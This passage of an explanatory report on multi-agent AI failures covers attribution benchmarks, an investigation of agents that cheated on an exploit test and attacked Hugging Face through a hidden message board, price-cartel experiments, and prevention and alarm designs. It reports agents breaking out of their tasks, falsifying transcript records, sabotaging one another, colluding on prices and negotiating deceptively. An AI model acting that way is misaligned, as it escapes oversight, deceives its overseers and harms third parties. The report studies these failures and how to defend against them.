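The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids both awkward answers. The errors are added one at a time, in every possible order, and an error's share of the blame is the fraction of orders in which adding it turns success into failure. In the parcel case, the first error added always causes the failure, while in the price case the second does. Each error comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so each gets half the blame in both cases.

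| | Lost parcel | Wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Does one error alone cause the failure? | Yes, either one | No |
| Decisive errors under the counterfactual test | None | Both |
| Shapley shares | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Repairs needed | Both | Either one |

Two agents can be equally to blame for a failure whether either agent's error is enough to cause it or both errors are needed. Suppose each agent makes an error independently in 10% of jobs. If either error is enough to lose a parcel, the company loses 19% of its parcels, and it still loses 10% after one agent is fixed. If both errors are needed to show a wrong price, the company shows one in only 1% of cases, and fixing either agent prevents all of them. A manager who knew only that each agent was half to blame couldn't tell whether one repair would be enough.

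To find out how two errors interact, the manager needs to know what each does alone. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the manager can subtract the results for each error alone from the result for both together. Either error alone causes the failure with the parcel, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Neither error alone causes the failure with the price, so the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A negative number means that the errors duplicate each other, and a positive number means that they do harm only in combination. But the number of combinations to test doubles with each added error, so a run with ten suspected errors has 1,024.

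Test sets for failure attribution usually use a rule that names one culprit, but the rules differ. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigns the failure to the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. In the example, that is the step where the agent typed the wrong price. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the point at which failure became inevitable. Under that rule, if a checker was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it, the checker is the culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps in each run, which is more useful for repairs because the easiest repair may not be at the step that a single-culprit rule selects.

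### Practical obstacles

An engineer may not notice that a run has failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Once someone notices the failure, four other things make its cause hard to find.

Runs can't be repeated exactly. An investigator can apply the counterfactual test by correcting a suspicious step and restarting from there, but the agents may then act differently for unrelated reasons. In the fund experiment, for example, 30 requests with identical instructions and no deliberate randomness led to different decisions. Suppose a restart succeeds 60% of the time even if nobody corrects the step. One success after a correction is then weak evidence that the step mattered. Five successes in a row are better evidence, because they would happen only about 8% of the time if the correction made no difference.

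A cause can also come long before its symptoms. In one run from *LongRCA Bench*, a group of agents planned a trip. At step 73, the lodging agent treated prices per night as totals for two nights. Later agents repeatedly checked the plan and corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities, but left the lodging total unchanged. Across the 1,140 failed runs in this test set, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs more than 100 steps followed it.

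When agents belong to different organisations, no one may have the whole record. If a shop's agent grants a refund that it should have refused, the shop can read the conversation but not the instructions that the customer's agent was following. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents have separate principals, private information or isolated workspaces. Chen and colleagues measured how much a partial record reduces the chance of finding the decisive step in a failure, though each system they tested had a single owner. A program identified that step in 30% of cases with the full record, but in only 17% with just the agents' outputs.

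Finally, an agent's account of its actions may omit what influenced it, as when Check Point's agent followed its teammates' example without mentioning them.

### A list of failure types

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers now widely use to describe how groups of agents fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure.

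*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three categories that these types fall into. System design issues include tasks with no rule for when to stop and agents that violate their assigned roles. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another told it. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the work. The agent's approval of the £4 price would belong in this category.

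Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label traces, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched those of human experts with 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the 94% is the plain rate of agreement, a kappa of 0.77 implies about 74% agreement by chance alone. This is plausible because most types of failure are absent from most runs, so two raters can often agree just by answering "no". The model's labels are still much better than chance, but less reliable than the 94% makes them sound.

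*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models won't be enough to prevent all these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. Models have improved a lot since then. In Anthropic's tests where the facts were scattered among agents, Mythos 5 groups did far better than the other groups, though still worse than a single agent with all the facts. This suggests that a better model can reduce problems that look organisational, even if it doesn't remove them.

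The taxonomy is also based only on traces from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. It therefore has no category for some failures between agents with separate principals, and its category for lost conversation history doesn't apply when each agent keeps its own history.

### How often programs find the right step

An engineer can know the type of failure without knowing where it happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that marks the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some of the methods tested did worse than random guessing.

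Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because each agent usually acts several times. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 and acts again at step 9, a program that picks step 9 is wrong about the step but right about the agent. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* still found that every method it tested was markedly worse at naming the step than at naming the agent.

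Who&When records only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its 184 failures can't be reliably attributed from those outputs alone. They built a new test set, TraceElephant, with full records of 220 failures and software that can restart a run from any point. The table compares the best results on these two sets with those on *LongRCA Bench*, whose runs are much longer.

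| Test set | Records | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | Outputs only, 22 steps on average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | Full records, with restarts | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench (2026) | Long runs, 156 steps on average | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The TraceElephant figures apply when the program is given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the share of correct steps drops to 27.6%. Restarting runs added only about three percentage points to the share of correct steps, so full records mattered much more than the ability to experiment.

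The results get worse on longer, more realistic records. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods identified the right step in 30% to 36% of Who&When cases, but only 3% to 13% of the team's own cases. The tasks also differed, so length may not explain the whole drop. The team's new method, which retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with earlier instructions, identified the right step in 24.1% of the team's cases. It identified the right agent in 51.1%, but always naming the role most often at fault in each source of tasks would have scored 40.3%.

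People also find it hard to identify the cause of a failure. When two student annotators judged the same run, they chose the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 reviewed runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. Failures without a single clear cause are therefore probably rarer in the test set than in ordinary use.

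Very long records create another difficulty: a model finds a plausible cause and stops before reading the evidence that would contradict it. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this as settling too early in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*. On 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), they told the model over several rounds to challenge its answer and look at material it hadn't yet examined. Opus 4.8's score for identifying the type of error rose from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1, compared with 0.479 when they only asked it to reconsider.

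The benefit depended on the model and the record. GPT-5.5 improved just as much when asked only to reconsider. On 33 research tasks, Opus 4.8 found the faulty passage in five cases, up from about three. On short records, extra rounds often led the model to abandon a correct answer.

These programs are accurate enough to suggest where an engineer should look first, but not to settle which company should pay for the damage. The test sets also consist entirely of failed attempts at an assigned task by systems that were each built by a single developer, so none of them tests whether a program could find the cause of a conflict between two companies' agents.

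### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which led to an unusually detailed public investigation of a group failure. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other while doing so.

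According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which gave them access to some of Hugging Face's internal systems and data.

OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour earlier. OpenAI reports that agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, and that an internal team noticed such activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked unusual activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication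 between agents mattered.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up new message boards, and they later got out through a different weakness. As with the lost parcel, removing one sufficient cause left another in place. The agents still had impossible tasks and were still inclined to look for each other.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The timeline supports Axios' account, since responders knew about a message board two weeks before the attack.

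The evidence was also split between two companies. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that during its own investigation it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies realised only then, a week after the attack had ended, that they were probably investigating the same incident.

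### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both AI safety organisations), who spent six days at its offices. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The copy contained 1.2 million entries because agents had split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators had to reassemble these files before tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them.

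The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

METR's first sample contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can't show how many agents used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI later provided a broader set of transcripts, selected for contact with the board, and METR says this significantly changed its report.

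Parts of the record were false because agents had altered the recorded results of some of their actions in at least 96 transcripts. The examples METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler alterations.

Three people couldn't read all the material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one attacker wrote a harmless-sounding description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, the analysing agent didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

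GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the model lied in the analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The investigators checked what they could by hand, and say the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

### Motive and peer influence

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's later analysis suggests a different main motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their work, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 seemed to be mainly after the scoring program, and about 30 mainly after solutions or earlier records. A model sorted the agents by motive and the investigators didn't check its work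 closely, so the analysis is better evidence that the early account was incomplete than that it was wrong.

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they were interested in scoring because they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. If the agents had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. They had drawn the false belief from a paper about the test and repeated it to each other, and it may have been as necessary to the attack as the impossible tasks.

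METR also concluded that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. When the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

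This is strong evidence that the board helped the attack spread, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from imitation. The agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, so many might have made the same choice after reading about the same opportunity, whatever the others did. Participation rose rapidly after one agent found a way in and another posted instructions. Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason, though the Check Point experiment suggests that agents may not mention such influence. To measure the effect of imitation, researchers would need to compare agents that saw others join with agents that had the same information but didn't see anyone join.

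Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent appears to have dropped the idea.

### What limited access left open

The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they couldn't test whether the agents would have attacked without the board, or if their tasks had been possible. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. If so, the attack might have lasted longer without that shutdown.

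OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the adequacy of its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised the terms as extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

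The largest gap concerns training. OpenAI says it trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that an unintended message board was available during some of this training. The model may have learned during that training that contacting other agents helps with blocked tasks. If so, an important cause of the attack arose two months before it happened. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside METR's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, as the Flash Crash inquiry did.

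## Keeping agents from fighting

Explaining a failure among agents can take weeks, so preventing a conflict is usually easier than diagnosing one. The simplest remedies keep agents apart, while more ambitious ones help them resolve disagreements or change how they tend to behave. Each remedy addresses only some causes of conflict, and several also make it easier for agents to cooperate in ways that harm others.

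### Separate permissions and separate work

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a fight between agents more reliably than they prevent the fight. Without administrator rights, the agents in the turf-war experiment couldn't have locked each other out, so they would have gained much less by striking first. But an agent that may install a version of the backend can also replace one, so the Go agent could still have overwritten the Rust version every ten minutes.

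A stricter form of separation gives every file or service one owner, and other agents have to ask the owner for changes. This prevents accidental clashes, and some newer models seem to work this way without being told to. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into the project.

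In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few of them. The agents edited the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it touched. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files to a relatively high degree and still merged most of their work.

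Giving the agents prescribed roles, or making one chief executive, made little difference. Every model produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves. Sonnet 5's results therefore show that agents can share files without constant clashes, but not that sharing led to a better product.

Keeping agents separate does little harm if a job divides into independent parts. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in open-source software. A group of 45 agents that could talk to each other and search anywhere found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned one area, found 21 using 6.5 million. Inside the assigned areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, but about half of the group's finds lay outside those areas. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the independent agents caught some that the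 group missed, but their fixed assignments also kept them away from places where they might have found more.

### Locks that expire

Agents can take turns changing a live backend, since they can't divide it among themselves. A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something, and an expiry time releases the lock if that agent disappears. Suppose the program that installs new versions of the backend had accepted changes only from the agent holding a lock, and the lock lasted 30 minutes unless the holder renewed it.

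At 10:00 the Rust agent takes the lock. At 10:05 the Go agent requests it, and the program returns a message that a migration to Rust is under way. In the real experiment, agents discovered each other when their work stopped running, and they assumed sabotage. With the lock, the Go agent learns about the conflicting task before it has lost any work.

Suppose the Rust agent renews the lock at 10:20 and then stalls. The lock expires at 10:50 and passes to the Go agent. Without an expiry time, the stalled agent would block the others until a person intervened.

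At 11:00 the Rust agent starts working again. It reads in its own notes that it holds the lock, so it tries to install its version over the Go agent's unfinished work. Enactor A made the same mistake in the AWS outage. To prevent this, the program numbers each turn and rejects any change with an old number. The Rust agent's turn was number 1 and the current turn is number 2, so its change fails. The Go agent still has to check whether the Rust agent left the backend half migrated, and restore the last working version if it did.

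A short lock may expire while an agent is still planning, while a long one keeps the other agents waiting after a crash. Automatic renewal can defeat the expiry time if it continues after the agent has stalled. The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment wrote background programs to request slots, and an agent could just as easily write one that keeps renewing its lock. A limit on the total length of a turn would prevent this.

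A lock would have worked well for the mathematics agents that shut each other down, because they only needed to take turns. It wouldn't have settled the dispute over the backend. Once the Rust agent finished, the Go agent could take the lock and replace Rust with Go, and the TypeScript agent could then replace Go with TypeScript. If each agent later checked whether its version was still live, the cycle would repeat. The agents wouldn't be sabotaging each other, but the company would keep paying for rewrites until someone chose a language.

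The lock also has to be protected from the agents, because an agent with administrator rights over the machine that runs the lock could delete it.

### Settling conflicting orders

Agents need a way to find out that their orders conflict, and someone with the authority to change those orders. A message channel can help them discover conflicts. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for problems such as the flooded job queue, but expects success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. The game-building agents all had a forum, but the older models still opened hundreds of unproductive pull requests.

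A message from another agent is also an unverified claim. A record written by the system that assigns tasks is more reliable, and that system could compare tasks before any agent starts work. This comparison would have shown that three agents had been told to rewrite the same backend in different languages. It would probably have missed the conflict between the agent that kept a spare server running and the one that switched off idle servers, because neither task referred to the other. Companies that share such a record could list each resource and the planned change to it without revealing secrets such as the highest price a buyer will pay.

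Once agents know that their orders conflict, they should stop and ask a person. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes a similar test, which gave models computer tasks that couldn't be done as intended. One task was to label an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) that didn't exist. The model was supposed to report that the issue was missing, but an overeager one might create it and label it. Opus 4.8 overstepped less often than any earlier Claude model, and instructions could reduce the rate further. Yet Opus 4.8 agents sabotaged each other in the turf-war experiment, so a model that stops when something is missing won't necessarily stop when another agent is in its way.

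Requiring agents to ask also fails if nobody answers. Agents then need a safe default, such as leaving the last working version in place, and a named person who must decide by a certain time. They shouldn't ask about every small overlap, because someone who receives hundreds of requests a day will start approving them without reading them.

### Mediators and promises others can check

Agents from different companies may have no common manager to ask. A mediator, a third program that both agents trust, can solve the prisoner's dilemma for them. The two agents on a test server face this dilemma when each finishes 3 jobs if both share, 1 if both grab, and none if it shares while the other grabs.

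Suppose each agent may hand its decision to a mediator. If both do, the mediator makes both share. If only one does, the mediator grabs on that agent's behalf. When B has handed over its decision, A finishes 3 jobs by doing the same, 1 by grabbing and none by sharing. When B hasn't, A does as well by handing over its decision as by grabbing. So whatever B does, A is never worse off for handing over its decision.

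Using a mediator deals with the problem of promises that nobody can enforce, provided that the mediator controls both agents' access to the server. It doesn't deal with private information, because an agent that would lie to its rival about how much damage a fight would do has much the same reason to lie to a mediator.

An agent can also give up a permission to make a promise that others can check. If the Go agent has its permission to install software suspended until Friday, the Rust agent can confirm this in the list of permissions, which is stronger evidence than a line in the Go agent's instructions. But the Go agent's principal might restore the permission. An agent could also make a threat more believable in the same way, by giving up its ability to back down.

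### Surrogate goals

If bargaining fails anyway, a surrogate goal can reduce the harm. It is an extra goal that diverts threats towards something the principal doesn't care about. Suppose a rival's agent tells a bakery's agent to give up its market stall, or the rival will spend $100 on adverts attacking the bakery. The adverts would cost the bakery $500 in sales, and its agent gives in to such threats 40% of the time. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

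1. The bakery's owner chooses an action that would cost the rival just as much but do the bakery no harm, such as the rival burning $100 of its own money.
2. The owner makes the agent respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it responds to the threat of adverts, so it gives in 40% of the time.
3. The rival learns about this and threatens to burn money instead. Its chance of winning the stall and its possible cost are the same as before.
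4. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the rival loses $100 and the bakery loses nothing.

If the rival always carries out its threats, the bakery's average loss from them falls from $300 (60% of $500) to zero. The rival is no worse off, which is an advantage over a policy of refusing all threats. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the owner doesn't have to judge how strong the rival's position is, as the owner would when deciding how much to pay to be left alone.

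However, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. The owner could give it one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts, but a rival that ignored the surrogate goal would then carry out its harmful threats more often. The rival also has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model such a goal:

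- A prompt explained the idea and gave examples of which threats it covered.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
- A three-step program asked the model whether a message contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and asked it to respond to the new version. Each step was a separate request, so the model that chose the response couldn't see that the original threat was harmless.
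- A variant of the three-step program used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers first had to correct how the models handled threats in general. Some models never seemed to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to serious ones. The researchers changed the instructions to prevent this, but the original behavior is a bad sign for anyone planning to let such models bargain unaided.

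Fine-tuning did best at making the model treat both kinds of threat alike, slightly better than the three-step program and much better than the prompt. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat. The three-step program changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10% when it didn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions.

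The three-step program had the fewest side effects because messages without a threat to burn money passed through unchanged. It still relied on the model to write threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable responses.

The models could only give in or refuse. In real disputes, a target might run its own adverts in reply, and it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be. The experiments also included no threatening agent, so they show that developers can give a model a surrogate goal, but not that a rival would aim its threats at it. Surrogate goals also wouldn't have helped much in the turf-war experiment, where agents sabotaged each other to keep their own versions running and often hid what they were doing.

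### What training changes

The tools above mostly don't change an agent's inclinations, but training can. The clearest evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a set of simulated vending-machine businesses built by Andon Labs. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 business training but left it out of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 behaved better in the simulations.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model no longer behaved deceptively and did not seek power, but still formed price cartels, though less often than earlier models. In one case it agreed to a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against competitors that broke such agreements. When it refused to behave unethically, it seemed to fear bad consequences rather than object on ethical grounds, so it might behave differently if it thought nobody would catch it.

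Opus 4.8 was also easier to exploit. According to Andon Labs, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. Starting with $500, it ended the simulated year with $2,992, while Opus 4.7 ended with $10,937.

The missing training, which Anthropic blames, is probably only part of the explanation. The figures come from runs at the highest reasoning effort setting. At a lower setting, the gap was much smaller, with Opus 4.8 making $5,787 and Opus 4.7 making $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's long reasoning filled its working memory, which forced it to condense its records more often and made it lose information.

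The improvement in honesty didn't last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned, and that price cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also joined or proposed price coordination, although it had noted that price fixing could break American law. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new training to restore business skills while keeping the model honest. If these later models received such training, it didn't fully succeed.

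Training agents to cooperate has its own risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI partly blames training to work under a lead agent for the agents' deference to one another in the Hugging Face attack. It expects other kinds of group training to cause problems too. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions might exaggerate them or hide their work so that others can't claim it, and agents with strict limits on message length might develop shorthand that people can't read. Adding a model to penalise such behaviour could teach agents to conceal it. These claims rest on arguments rather than measurements. To test them directly, researchers could train copies of one model in different ways and put them through the same dispute.

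### When peace becomes collusion

Agents that are good at making peace may also be good at colluding, because both require them to find a deal, trust each other and keep their agreements. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers used their private channel to fix minimum prices. In the first round, one of them also suggested dividing up the market, saying it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches".

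Without the channel, the sellers still matched each other's public prices, which can be enough to keep prices high without a secret agreement. Suppose five sellers pay $10 for an item, charge $15 and share 100 customers equally, so each makes $100. If one cuts its price to $14 and the others match it before any customers switch, each makes $80, so no seller gains from the cut.

Separating agents can have the same effect. Assigning each file to one agent keeps coding agents from clashing, but dividing products among sellers in the same way creates monopolies. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether rules could prevent this in *Institutional AI* (2026). In their simulated market, two firms run by language models chose how much of each of two products to make, without exchanging messages.

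In the earlier experiment they were replicating, the price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50. If both firms compete in both products, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make for $40 and charges the most profitable price, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800.

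The researchers compared a market without rules, a market in which each firm's prompt banned collusion, and a market with enforced penalties. In the third market, an ordinary program monitored public data for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced their fines. The table shows the share of the 90 runs under each set of rules that reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale of collusion.

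| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The small improvement from the ban could easily be due to chance, and the ban's effect varied between models. On the scale from 0 to 4, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Each average comes from only 15 runs. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

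Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if its size times the chance of incurring it is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. That fine is large enough to deter the firms if the program catches them at least 56% of the time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the ban. Firms facing penalties also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while the others had only a fixed text, so some of the benefit may have come from the feedback. The program also penalised the same patterns that the researchers counted as collusion, so a firm could have learned to stay just below the limits. The researchers acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed limits. The threat of penalties also didn't stop firms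 from trying to collude, since the program issued 427 fines and acted against firms in 81 of the 90 runs.

Even so, the results suggest that a sentence in a prompt may not be enough to prevent fights. A requirement to stop and ask a person is more dependable if software enforces it, for example by blocking the installation of any version of a backend while a dispute about it is open.

A company deciding which agreements between agents to allow has to consider whether they harm anyone else. Two agents taking turns on a test server harm nobody, but when two sellers stop competing, their customers pay more. Agents that share a codebase should usually be able to communicate. Agents that set competing prices, check each other's work or take part in separate tests should not, although this is hard to enforce. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute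 in which Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs.

Even reliability in keeping agreements isn't always desirable. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its business rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Breaking truces would be a serious fault in a shared codebase, but customers benefit when an agent breaks an agreement to keep prices high.

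## Detecting a dangerous build-up and halting it

No combination of locks, rules and training prevents every failure, so whoever runs a group of agents also has to be able to spot growing trouble and stop it. Checking the agents individually isn't enough. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that every trading program in an economy can pass its own audit while the economy as a whole stays fragile.

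### What to measure in a group

The most direct warning sign is that each round of reactions is larger than the last. An engineer can estimate the feedback gain, the ratio of one round's size to the previous one's, by multiplying two measurements. Suppose 100 extra requests slow a server by half a second, and each extra second of delay leads the agents to send 160 more requests. The 100 requests then produce 80 more, so the gain is 0.8 and a surge dies out. If an update makes the agents send 220 more requests per second of delay, the gain is 1.1 and the next surge will grow. Kohli estimates the gain of automated selling in a similar way, from how far prices move when agents sell and how much agents sell after prices fall. Such estimates can be too high if something else, such as bad news, causes both the price falls and the selling.

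Queue length matters because it can change the gain. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulated server, customers' software starts repeating requests once the queue passes 140, so an alarm at 100 would give engineers some time to act.

Similarity is harder to measure, because agents may make the same choice for a good reason. Ross and colleagues excluded such agreement using a formula they had fitted to each model's decisions in separate scenarios. A company could do the same with its own agents by giving them identical test cases. But if the formula omits a good reason, agreement for that reason will look like a shared habit.

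The most useful way to detect conflict is to count cases where two agents repeatedly undo each other's work, one reversing a change and the other restoring it. Counting single reversals would mostly pick up routine maintenance, as it did with Wikipedia's bots.

Some build-ups don't show up in any of these numbers. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them there was no list. The agents weren't overloading anything or undoing each other's work, so a record of who had created the file, and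 from what source, would have been more useful than a count.

### An alarm and its false alarms

Suppose a company runs several hundred coding agents and counts how many times each hour two of them undo each other's changes. The count averages 4 in ordinary hours and 12 when some of the agents are fighting. An alarm goes off when the count reaches a chosen limit. The table is based on the assumption that these exchanges occur independently at these average rates (a Poisson distribution).

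| Limit per hour | False alarms in 30 days | Fights detected in the first hour | Fights detected within three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 91% | over 99% |
| 10 | 6 | 76% | 99% |
| 12 | 0.7 | 54% | 90% |

If there is one real fight a month, a limit of 8 produces about 40 false alarms for each fight it detects, and the staff will soon stop checking them. A limit of 12 produces less than one false alarm a month but often takes longer to detect a fight. In the turf-war experiment, a three-hour delay would have taken up most of the time available, and Mythos 5 agents had usually made peace by then.

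The company could set two limits. At 8 it could slow down the agents involved, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and at 12 it could pause them and call a person. It should expect more false alarms than the table shows, because one renamed folder can set off dozens of harmless corrections at once, which makes real counts vary more than they would if corrections were independent.

### Warnings before a collapse

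This alarm detects a fight only after it has started. Slower recovery from small shocks might give an earlier warning. Ecologists and physicists have studied this slowdown, which occurs in many systems as they approach a tipping point. In a feedback loop, for example, each round multiplies a disturbance by the gain, so disturbances fade more slowly as the gain rises toward 1. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, which makes the readings fluctuate more.

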